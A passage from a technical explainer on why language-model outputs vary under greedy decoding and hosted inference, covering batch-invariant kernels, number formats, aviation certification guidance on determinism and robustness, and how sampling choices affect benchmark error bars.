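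After the first changed token, the rest of the text usually changes too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then repeated them under normal traffic. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most had almost no further run of matching tokens after it.

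Rounding can make a greedy decoder's output vary, but how often each answer appears at temperature zero is a poor guide to the probability the model gives it. If the two continuations for Feynman's birthplace were nearly tied, plain sampling would have picked each about half the time, whereas the server picked one of them 99.2% of the time.

### Number formats and hardware

The number format can also change the output. A company may run one copy of a model in BF16 and another in FP16, a 16-bit format that represents numbers in steps one-eighth as large but covers a narrower range. Du and colleagues compared the two with greedy decoding on the same GPU, mainly using models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts, depending on the model and the test. Repeated runs in the same format produced identical text every time.

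They then looked more closely at TinyLlama's answers to 100 math problems. The answers differed between formats on 59 of them. The top-two margin averaged 0.039 where the texts diverged and 5.73 at matched points in the answers that agreed. The rounding error accumulated inside the network was about the same size in both groups. In 30 of the 59 cases, the two leading tokens had exactly equal logits in BF16, so the coarser format had erased any difference between them.

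Du and colleagues tested this explanation by recomputing the final multiplication in FP32 whenever the margin fell below 0.001. This raised the share of identical texts from 41% to 63% and slowed the model by less than 4%. Recomputing it at every step did slightly worse, at 60%, because it also changed some choices on which the two formats had agreed. Recomputing in FP32 had no benefit by itself with batches of eight or more.

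Different outputs often lead to the same result. On a programming test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical text in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2% of the problems, but its programs had the same test outcome for 97.6%. Math results were less stable, although the same model got 27 of 100 problems right in BF16 and 28 in FP16. The totals were close because nine problems were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19 changed between right and wrong. For a more accurate Llama model, only 2% of problems changed between right and wrong.

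Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware instead. They ran four models greedily in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviations across these settings on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest math problems:

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 | Answer length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
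| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 tokens | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0 | 119 tokens | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, and their answers varied far more in length. Their accuracy figures look worse partly because the test is short. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. On a set of 500 math problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. Even on that set, more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point when run in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

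FP32 makes the rounding differences so small that they rarely change the top token, although the order of addition can still vary. It takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues also built a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the network's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

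### How much hosted models vary

People who use a model through a company's service usually can't see the batch, the hardware or the number format. Atil, Aykent and colleagues measured their combined effect in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), before Thinking Machines Lab explained the role of batch size. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

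The wording of the responses varied much more than the answers. In a task about humorous changes to the names of films and bands, GPT-4o did not produce the same text in all ten runs for any of the 250 questions, but it chose the same answer every time for 95% of them. In college math, it gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the 100 questions. Across the models, longer responses tended to vary more.

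Atil and colleagues speculated that the variation came from techniques that servers use to save time, including batching. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without these techniques, its output was the same every time. This fits the batch-size explanation, although a hosted service's output may also vary because the service sends requests to different kinds of hardware.

In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) propose expressing this variation as a temperature. A service's background temperature is the setting at which a model with no randomness except sampling would vary as much as the service does at temperature zero. The comparison makes some sense because low-temperature sampling, like the hidden randomness, mainly affects choices between tokens with nearly equal scores. At a temperature of 0.05,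 a sampler choosing between two tokens picks the lower-scoring one about 27% of the time if the logit margin is 0.05, but only about twice in a billion draws if the margin is 1.

To estimate the figure for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, Messina and Scotta asked it 200 questions 100 times each at temperature zero. For each question, they calculated what fraction of the answers matched the most common one. They then ran a small open model locally at many temperatures and found the temperature that gave the most similar fractions. Using one such model, they estimated 0.05, and using another, 0.10, averaging 0.075. With only 30 questions per model, the averages were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.

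These estimates are rough, since changing the reference model doubled the estimate for GPT-4.1 nano. The answers were also limited to 32 tokens, so an estimate of zero does not mean that longer answers would be identical. In the Feynman experiment, the first difference came at token 103.

### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by dividing each sum the same way for every batch size. Attention, the operation in which each token draws on earlier ones, needs particular care because its sums grow with the text. The usual method chooses the number of pieces to suit the current workload, so the boundaries between them move. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead. For example, a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

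With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown by requesting 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention program took 42. The company had made little effort to optimize the code.

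SGLang's developers built on this work. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), their deterministic mode was 34% slower than normal mode on average. In the test where outputs varied most, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The developers recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

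The mode also works at temperatures above zero. SGLang computes the Gumbel noise for each choice from the request's seed, so the noise, like the logits, doesn't depend on the batch. *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's documentation for its equivalent mode, gives example settings with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42. Greedy decoding is therefore not necessary for repeatable output, nor is it sufficient without batch invariance.

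When one request in a batch needs repeatable output, it slows down all the others. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one request needed deterministic output, all 11 had to use the slower programs, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 system first generates tokens with the fast programs. For requests that need repeatable output, it then recomputes the recent tokens in groups of a fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If a token doesn't match, the system replaces it with the recomputed one, discards everything after it, and continues from there. Rechecking is fast because the network can process many known tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. When one of 11 requests needed repeatable output, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

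In late 2026, vLLM still described its batch-invariant mode as a beta feature. The mode supports many open-weight models and chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, but switches off some optimizations. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* shows that one of SGLang's three most common attention programs cannot reuse stored results in deterministic mode.

Deterministic modes can also slow generation much more than the early tests suggested. Xin and colleagues ran models with 30 and 70 billion parameters on four GPUs and measured the time per output token. Depending on the model and the traffic, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as its normal mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The larger models, multiple GPUs and realistic traffic probably explain much of the difference from the 34% slowdown LMSYS reported.

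Newer methods avoid most of this slowdown. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast programs but fixes in advance the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that keeping the batch's shape fixed adds 5.4% to 6.9% overhead, compared with a slowdown of more than two times for vLLM's batch-invariant mode. *CoRun* (2026) similarly pads batches to one of a few repeatable shapes. This works because most GPU programs treat every position in a batch alike, so a request's result depends on the batch's size but not on the request's position.

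Even with batch invariance, a greedy result can change on a different type of GPU or in a new version of the program, because either can add numbers in a different order. Anyone trying to reproduce the result therefore needs to know the GPU type, the program version and the number format.

### Rounding differences in reinforcement learning

Small differences in probability can matter even when they don't change any tokens. In reinforcement learning, developers often use one program to generate a model's responses quickly and another to train the model on them. Both programs use the same weights, but their arithmetic differs, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same response. But the training method may assume the responses came from exactly the distribution it is adjusting.

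Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems in three ways. In the first, the lab ignored the difference between the probabilities computed by the program that generated responses and the program that trained on them, and the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the lab corrected for the difference by reweighting the responses, as in importance sampling. It also went smoothly when both programs computed exactly the same probabilities, which made the correction unnecessary.

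This was only one run of each method, and training runs can differ by chance. But Xin and colleagues also saw an ordinary run collapse, while one that used Detent to match the probabilities exactly stayed stable. In their tests of ordinary systems, the two programs computed exactly the same probability for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens.

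## How deterministic, repeatable and predictable differ

A user who controls only one prompt on a busy server may be unable to repeat a reply, even when the server is deterministic for the operator, who controls its full input. We can't tell from either fact whether anyone could have predicted the reply.

### What determinism requires

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment. If it could also do the calculations, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, past or future.

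Laplace explained determinism through what a perfect predictor could know, but philosophers now usually define it without a predictor. Carl Hoefer's entry on causal determinism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls a world deterministic if its state at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. A world could be deterministic in this sense even if no one could ever learn its state or calculate what follows.

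Computer scientists apply the same idea to programs. The state is everything the program has stored, and a rule F plays the part of the laws of nature:

$$(s_{t+1},\,y_t) = F(s_t,\,x_t)$$

Here s_t is the state at step t, x_t is the input, and y_t is the output. The program is deterministic if F gives exactly one result for each combination of state and input.

Some definitions of determinism leave out the system's state. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses this one in its guidance on machine learning: "A system is deterministic if when given identical inputs, it produces identical outputs." The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, gives a similar definition in its glossary. This definition works for systems that start afresh each time, but a pseudo-random generator does not meet it. The toy generator described earlier, which multiplies its state by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder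 after division by 16, takes no input after the seed. With the seed 1, it returns 0.5 the first time and 0.6875 the second, because its state changes between calls even though its rule stays the same.

Whether a system is deterministic depends on what counts as its state and input. A sampler that takes its seed from the computer's clock is deterministic if the clock reading counts as input, but not if only the prompt does. Even a series of dice throws would count as deterministic if the state included the list of results, so readers learn little from a claim of determinism unless they know what the state contains.

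### What repeatability requires

Repeatability concerns results rather than what causes them. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard dictionary of measurement science, defines it as how closely measurements agree when the same people repeat them over a short time, in the same place and with the same procedure and instrument. It defines reproducibility as how closely measurements agree when the people, places and instruments change. Both are matters of degree, and laboratories often express them as a standard deviation.

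The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, uses three terms for experiments:

| Term | Who runs the experiment | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team | The same |
| Reproducibility | A different team | The same |
| Replicability | A different team | A different one |

A researcher who reruns a greedy decoding test on the same GPU is checking repeatability. A second laboratory is checking reproducibility if it uses the first one's model and code, and replicability if it writes its own code. Until 2020, the ACM used "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round, so older papers may use them in the opposite sense.

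Repeatability also depends on what counts as the same result. On one task tested by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o's final answers were fairly repeatable, but its wording was not at all repeatable.

A result can be repeatable even when chance affects how the program reaches it. Quicksort, a common method of sorting a list, picks one item, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and then does the same to each part. Many versions pick the item at random, so the steps differ from run to run, but a list of distinct numbers always ends up in the same order.

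### Predictable by whom, and how accurately

EASA defines predictability as how far someone can correctly forecast, in quantitative terms, what state a system will be in, and adds that missing information or excessive complexity can limit it. By this definition, predictability depends on the forecaster as well as the system.

Suppose two people see the toy generator return 0.5. One knows the rule, works out that the state must be 8, and correctly predicts that the next number will be 0.6875. The other doesn't know the rule and can only guess.

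Predictability also depends on computing power. Security software uses pseudorandom number generators whose output no one can feasibly predict without the seed. An attacker with unlimited computing power who knew the algorithm and had seen enough of its output could try every seed until one matched, then predict the rest. But a 256-bit seed has about 10^77 possible values, which is too many to try in practice.

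The limits set by accuracy are clearest in the logistic map, a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, and so on. Nothing in the rule is random, but suppose a forecaster measures the starting value as 0.301 instead of 0.3:

| Step | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
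| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

The error grows unevenly, but on average it doubles at each step. To see why, write x as sin²(πθ). The rule then gives

$$4\sin^2(\pi\theta)\cos^2(\pi\theta) = \sin^2(2\pi\theta)$$

so each step simply doubles θ. In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left. The digit that crosses the point no longer matters, because adding a whole number to θ leaves x unchanged. Each step therefore uses up one binary digit of the starting value, and a forecaster who knows 33 digits has nothing left to go on after about 33 steps.

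If the starting error is e and the largest acceptable error is a, the forecast is useful for roughly

$$n \approx \log_2(a/e)$$

steps. With a starting error of 10^-10, the error is as large as the whole range of x after about 33 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely adds only ten steps.

Scientists call systems with this kind of sensitivity chaotic, although Robert Bishop's entry on chaos in the *Stanford Encyclopedia* discusses several competing definitions. Rounding errors alone can make the results diverge. In exact arithmetic, 4x(1 − x) equals 4x − 4x², but a computer rounds the two differently. With standard 64-bit numbers, the rounding errors start at about 10^-16, so programs using the two formulas give unrelated values after a little over 50 steps. Each program still produces exactly the same values every time it is run.

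Long-run averages of the logistic map are easy to predict. For almost every starting value, a third of the values in a long run fall below 0.25. Similarly, the best guess about a single throw of a fair die is right one time in six, but 6,000 throws will include about 1,000 sixes, with a standard deviation of 29. A forecast of between 940 and 1,060 sixes will be right about 96% of the time.

Averages can also make a process that involves no chance look random. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry on chance versus randomness, Antony Eagle distinguishes chance in the process that produces a sequence from disorder in the sequence itself. A fair coin involves chance but can produce ten heads in a row. A sampler with a fixed seed involves no chance, but to someone who doesn't know the seed, its output looks as random as any other sampler's.

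Here are the three properties for some of these systems:

| System | Deterministic | Repeatable | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map in one program | Yes | Yes | For a limited number of steps, or on average |
| Fair die | Perhaps, given its exact motion | No | Only over many throws |
| Quicksort with random picks | Not in its steps | Yes, in its result | Yes, in its result |
| Hosted greedy model | Yes, if the batch counts as input | Not for its users | In part |
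| Sampler with a fixed seed | Yes | Yes, with the same set-up | Exact words only by running it |

The hosted model is deterministic but not repeatable for its users. The seeded sampler is deterministic and repeatable but not easy to predict. The die is predictable in the long run, although no one can repeat a series of throws. An evaluator who has established one of the three properties therefore still has to check the other two.

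### Prediction by running a copy

Someone with an exact copy of a deterministic system can predict what it will do by running the copy first. Other predictions need fewer steps. For example, an astronomer can calculate where the moon will be on a date decades away without working through the days in between.

The toy generator has a shortcut of this sort. Applying its rule four times is the same as adding 4 to the state and keeping the remainder after division by 16, so one addition takes the state from 1 to 5. The logistic map has one too, because x after n steps is sin²(2ⁿπθ). This formula saves time but doesn't extend the forecast, because each extra step still requires another binary digit of θ. A system can therefore have a shortcut and still be unpredictable in practice.

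No one knows a comparable formula for a large language model's text. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it. Language models may be irreducible in this sense when the goal is to predict their exact words, but less precise predictions are often easy. For example, it was easy to predict that the model in phm's llama.cpp test would answer "Hello!" with a greeting, whatever the seed.

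If the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it, whether it counts as predictable depends on what the prediction is for. A company could run a copy of its customer-support agent in a test environment, see the copy refuse a refund, and stop the real agent before it does the same. This prediction is useful even though it takes as much computing as the action itself. It works only if the agent is repeatable, since otherwise the copy might approve a refund that the real agent refuses. It also requires the model's weights and settings, which users of most commercial models don't have.

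A copy of the model is much less useful to an evaluator who wants to know how the model will behave after release, because most of the prompts it will receive haven't been written yet, and even the possible short prompts are too numerous to try. For this purpose, a system whose outputs can only be found by running it is not predictable, and the evaluator has to look for patterns that hold across prompts.

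Those patterns can be statistical. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, its accuracy on questions of the same kind is probably between 88% and 92%. This estimate comes from testing many different questions. Rerunning the same 1,000 on a repeatable system would produce 900 correct answers again and would not narrow the range.

### The same question in different words

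Developers usually freeze a network after training, so its weights no longer change. With a greedy decoder and the same arithmetic, a frozen network will give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Even a thousand identical answers don't show how it will respond if the user rewords the question.

Engineers call the relevant property stability. EASA defines it for a model f as follows:

$$\|x'-x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x')-f(x)\| < \epsilon$$

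A model is stable if inputs that differ by less than δ produce outputs that differ by less than ε. The definition doesn't set values for δ and ε, so a claim that a model is stable means little unless it gives both. The definition also requires a way to measure the distance between inputs. For photographs, an engineer can compare the brightness of each pixel. For text, no simple measure works well, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

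Greedy decoding makes stability harder to achieve, because a slight rewording that moves "yes" from just above 50% to just below it reverses the answer. If a change of size d in the input moves each logit by at most L × d, the top token is certain to stay the same only while

$$d < \frac{m}{2L}$$

where m is the top-two margin. The 2 is there because the leading logit might fall while its rival rises. With L = 10, the customer-support agent's margin of 1.15 protects its choice against changes smaller than 0.0575, while a margin of 0.02 protects it only against changes smaller than 0.001.

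If a system takes continuous inputs, such as images, and always answers "yes" or "no", then a tiny change to some inputs will flip its answer, unless it gives every input the same answer. If an engineer gradually changes an image that gets "yes" into one that gets "no", the answer has to switch at some point, however small the steps. The probabilities the model gives to each answer can still change smoothly, which is one reason to examine its distribution as well as its chosen answer.

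Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that reordering a list can change which item a model tends to choose. They asked language models to choose at random, with equal probability, from a list of game moves. When the list read "left, right, up, down, fire", the models tended to choose "up". When it read "up, down, left, right, fire", they tended to choose "left" or "right". The two requests mean the same thing, but the models' answers were distributed differently. Sampling many answers to only one version would not have revealed this.

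### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation engineers have had to treat these properties separately because they want to use neural networks in systems such as cameras that watch for other aircraft. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe a joint project by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. They assume that the network is frozen before flight. Engineers then have to convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's hardware, and ideally the converted network gives the same output as the original for every input.

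Cima and colleagues warn that this can be hard, partly because a different order of floating-point operations can change the result. They suggest converting the network back and comparing it with the original. The comparison can show that the conversion preserved the network's structure, but not that the two machines round in the same way. Evidence about what a GPU computes can also be hard to get because manufacturers keep many of the details secret. Custom chips give engineers more control, but the engineers have to design and check the chips themselves.

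Engineers can also convert a network's numbers from 32-bit floating point to small integers, which some aircraft hardware processes faster. Integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the chip has room for the total, so the conversion can make a network more repeatable. But it also rounds the network's numbers. If each integer step represents 0.1, then 0.32 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The converted network could therefore repeat its outputs exactly and still be less accurate than the original.

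In a real-time system, the time a calculation takes must also be predictable, because even a correct collision warning is no help if it arrives too late. Cima and colleagues say that engineers need to limit both the variation in this time and its worst case. For example, they say that a network that produces a variable number of outputs may be unsuitable where there is a strict time limit.

EASA's guidance (concept paper Issue 02, March 2024) defines robustness separately from determinism. A robust system keeps performing as well as it should in every situation its developers can foresee, including unusual combinations of conditions, data unlike the training data, and deliberate attacks. In one of EASA's examples, an attacker projects images onto a runway, and a landing system wrongly warns the pilot of an object there. A deterministic system could give this false warning every time it received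 the same camera images.

The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) makes similar recommendations, but considers only static models, whose weights and structure stay fixed in use. It still calls for evidence about how such a model handles new, disturbed and unexpected inputs. According to The Air Current, the first efforts to certify machine learning for aircraft are also limited to frozen models, which may be deterministic on suitable hardware. Freezing the model makes its tests meaningful because the network in the aircraft is the one that engineers tested, but they still have to choose tests that cover the conditions it will meet.

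EASA (2026) has since released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and systems that may operate with no human present. The consultation closed in August 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators that September, EASA (2026) called for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", the conditions its developer designed it for. This evidence includes robustness tests and monitoring during use, and EASA suggests asking whether tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal ones. EASA had already proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act in November 2025.

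These documents are guidance and proposals, and EASA wrote the definitions in Issue 02 for narrower systems than chatbots. They are useful because they call for separate evidence about repeated inputs and new ones. A neural network on an aircraft takes a limited range of inputs, such as images from one camera within a stated range of heights and light levels. A chatbot's users can type anything, so its developer would find it much harder to declare an operational domain and test it thoroughly.

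### Models that have to choose at random

A model's output can also vary from run to run and still be too predictable. Gu and colleagues tested this with a simulated security guard. On each request, the model chose one of four servers to inspect, and the prompt told it to give each server an equal chance so that an attacker could not exploit it. They made 1,024 independent requests to each model.

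If the attacker knows how often the model inspects each server and attacks the one it inspects least, the attack succeeds with probability

$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

where p_i is the probability that the model inspects server i. With equal probabilities, this is 75%, which is the lowest the guard can achieve. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70.0% of the time and B 29.7%, but A only 0.2% and D only 0.1%. An attacker who always chose D would succeed 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did equally badly, and Gemini 3 Flash allowed 96.6% of attacks to succeed.

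Gu and colleagues also asked models for random digits and for draws from other distributions. Their statistical tests give a p-value, the probability of results at least this uneven if the model were sampling correctly. For the digits 0 to 9, the p-values of the four models in their main comparison were all below 10^-234. With enough samples, such tests can detect even trivial errors, so the server probabilities are better evidence of a large problem.

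The researchers tried temperatures from 0 to 10, and the models failed the tests at every setting. A rough calculation suggests why. If Gemini's choice of server were a single token, C would be 700 times as probable as D. Doubling the temperature would reduce this ratio to about 26, and raising the temperature tenfold would still leave C almost twice as probable. The models also began to make formatting mistakes at very high temperatures. A model that reasons step by step may settle on its choice before it writes the answer, so making the final token more random may have little effect.

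The researchers then switched off the reasoning and looked at the probabilities for the first token. The reasoning version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. The base version, before the later stages of training, gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%. Gu and colleagues suggest that those later stages may greatly increase the bias. Plain sampling reproduces the model's distribution faithfully, so the mismatch with the distribution the user asked for comes from the model, not the decoder.

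Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of its previous choices made the frequencies of the digits much more even, but the model then tended to avoid digits it had chosen recently, which made the next digit easier to guess. Similarly, a guard who repeatedly inspects servers in the order A, B, C, D visits each one exactly a quarter of the time, but an attacker who notices the pattern will always succeed. The 75% figure therefore applies only if each choice is independent of the earlier ones.

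The most capable models were much better at drawing from a requested distribution when the prompt supplied a random number for them to convert into a draw. They could also follow the steps of a simple pseudo-random generator when given its code and a seed, but this took too much computing to be practical for many draws. A programmer who needs a random choice can instead make the draw outside the model.

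### Rounding noise and open-endedness

Some researchers see unrepeatable behavior as potentially valuable. In the 2025 letter *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Georgii, Nakajima and colleagues argue that rounding and the order of parallel calculations create small amounts of noise, which the "chaotic dynamics" of neural networks amplify into unpredictable behavior. They connect this unpredictability to open-endedness, the ability to keep producing new things, as evolution does. They suggest that unrepeatability might be a basis for truly novel behavior, that designers could build it in deliberately, and that useful unpredictability could help people judge whether an artificial system has lifelike autonomy.

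The first part of the argument is well established: tiny rounding differences can produce different texts. Calling this "indeterminism" is more doubtful, because a process whose results depend on batch size can be deterministic in Hoefer's sense even if its users can't repeat those results.

Chaos may also not be the best description of how the differences grow. In the logistic map, the error doubles on average at each step until the forecast is useless. In greedy decoding, two runs can match for hundreds of tokens and then diverge at a single step where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Du and colleagues' results for TinyLlama suggest that the change in text depended mainly on how close those scores were, not on the size of the rounding error. This shows that text can change without chaotic growth, though it doesn't rule out such growth in other models or over longer calculations.

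The link to novelty is the weakest part of the case. Georgii and colleagues offer it as a proposal rather than an experimental result, and unrepeatability alone doesn't produce anything new. No one can reliably repeat a long series of dice throws, but a die only ever shows one of its six faces. A sampler with a fixed seed is repeatable, yet it can write a story that no one has written before. To test the proposal, researchers could compare a system that has rounding noise with a batch-invariant version that gets its variety from seeded sampling. If both kept producing new and useful work at the same rate, unrepeatability would not explain the novelty.

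## What benchmark scores measure with one greedy answer or many samples

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a way of marking the answers. Evaluators often use a model's benchmark score to predict how the model will do on new questions. They can ask each question once with greedy decoding, or sample several answers and combine them. These methods measure different things, even when the published scores have the same label.

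### Four scores for one question

Greedy accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly with greedy decoding. The other three scores are based on k sampled answers to each question. Average accuracy is the share of all sampled answers that are right. Pass@k is the share of questions with at least one right answer. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of questions for which the most common final answer is right.

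If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its expected average accuracy is p, however many answers the evaluator draws. All k answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In the A-B-C-D example, the model answers Z 40% of the time, X 36% and Y 24%. Z is the correct answer in the table, which compares this model with two others that answer in a single token. One chooses the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. The other has two options and chooses the wrong one 60% of the time.

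| Expected score | A-B-C-D, Z correct | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pass@5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Majority vote of 5, ties broken at random | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Majority vote of very many | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Average accuracy and pass@5 depend only on how often the model is right. Greedy accuracy and the majority vote also depend on how the model divides the other 60%. With enough samples, a majority vote settles on the most probable answer, which in the A-B-C-D example is not the greedy one. This can take many samples when two answers are close in probability. Z leads X by only four points, so a vote among 1,000 samples would still pick the wrong answer about 7% of the time.

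Models with the same average accuracy can have very different pass@k scores. Suppose one model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, while another is always right on 40% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both average 40%, but pass@5 is 92% for the first and 40% for the second.

When k is 1, pass@k is the same as average accuracy, so researchers often call the average "pass@1" even if they drew 64 answers to estimate it. Some also use the name for the score from a single greedy answer per problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the published scores of about 20 open models on AIME 2024, the set of 30 contest problems. The temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the number of answers per problem ranged from 1 to 64.

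### Two sources of error

A model's score would change if the evaluator drew different answers, and it would also change if the benchmark contained different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and splits the variance of the score into two parts:

$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{nk}$$

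Here n is the number of questions, k is the number of answers to each, and E means the average over questions. The first part comes from the choice of questions, since some are harder for the model than others. The second comes from random variation in the answers to each question. One right-or-wrong answer has variance p(1 − p), and averaging k answers divides that variance by k.

Suppose a test has 30 questions, and the model's chance of answering each one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its average accuracy is 50%, Var(p) is 1/12, and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, then depends on the method as follows:

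| Method | Error from questions | Error from answers | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per question | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 samples | 5.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 16 samples | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 64 samples | 5.3 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Greedy, run any number of times | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |

(The two errors combine as squares, so they don't simply add up.)

Greedy decoding removes the error from sampling answers but increases the error from sampling questions. Suppose each question has two options and a one-token answer, and the model's probability p of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. Greedy decoding turns every p above 0.5 into 1 and every p below 0.5 into 0. This raises Var(p) from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total error is the same as with one sampled answer per question.

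This holds in general. For a model with average accuracy a, Var(p) is at most a(1 − a), and it reaches that limit when every p is 0 or 1, as it is under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding therefore never reduces the error from the questions unless it also changes the average score, as in the earlier example where it scored 100% on questions that the model gets right 60% of the time.

With a standard error of 9.1 points, a 95% confidence interval around a score of 50% runs from about 32% to 68%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual method, which relies on the central limit theorem, tends to give error bars that are much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model gets all 30 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though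 a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score about 4% of the time.

The error from the choice of questions matters only if the evaluator wants to generalize beyond them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two exceptions in which the evaluator cares about the particular questions asked: a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. Only the noise in the answers matters in those cases.

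### Miller's advice on temperature

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature. This advice appears under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" In the example above, lowering the temperature moves the noise from the answers to the questions. In another of Miller's examples, it also changes the average score. If p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average accuracy is 67%, but greedy decoding gets 75% of the questions right. The variance from the choice of questions also becomes about five times as large.

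For questions with a one-token answer, Miller recommends reading the probability of the right token directly. This gives p itself, which removes the error from sampling answers and leaves the error from sampling questions unchanged. It doesn't work for models that reason before answering, or for services that don't provide the probabilities. In those cases, evaluators can draw several answers per question and average their scores. In the example where p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

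Multiple answers to the same question are not independent evidence about the model's skill. An evaluator who draws ten answers to each of 100 questions has 100 question averages, and treating the answers as 1,000 separate results would understate the standard error. Related questions cause the same problem. MGSM, for example, contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages. For one Anthropic model, the standard error was 0.86 points when Miller counted all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points when the calculation accounted for the translations.

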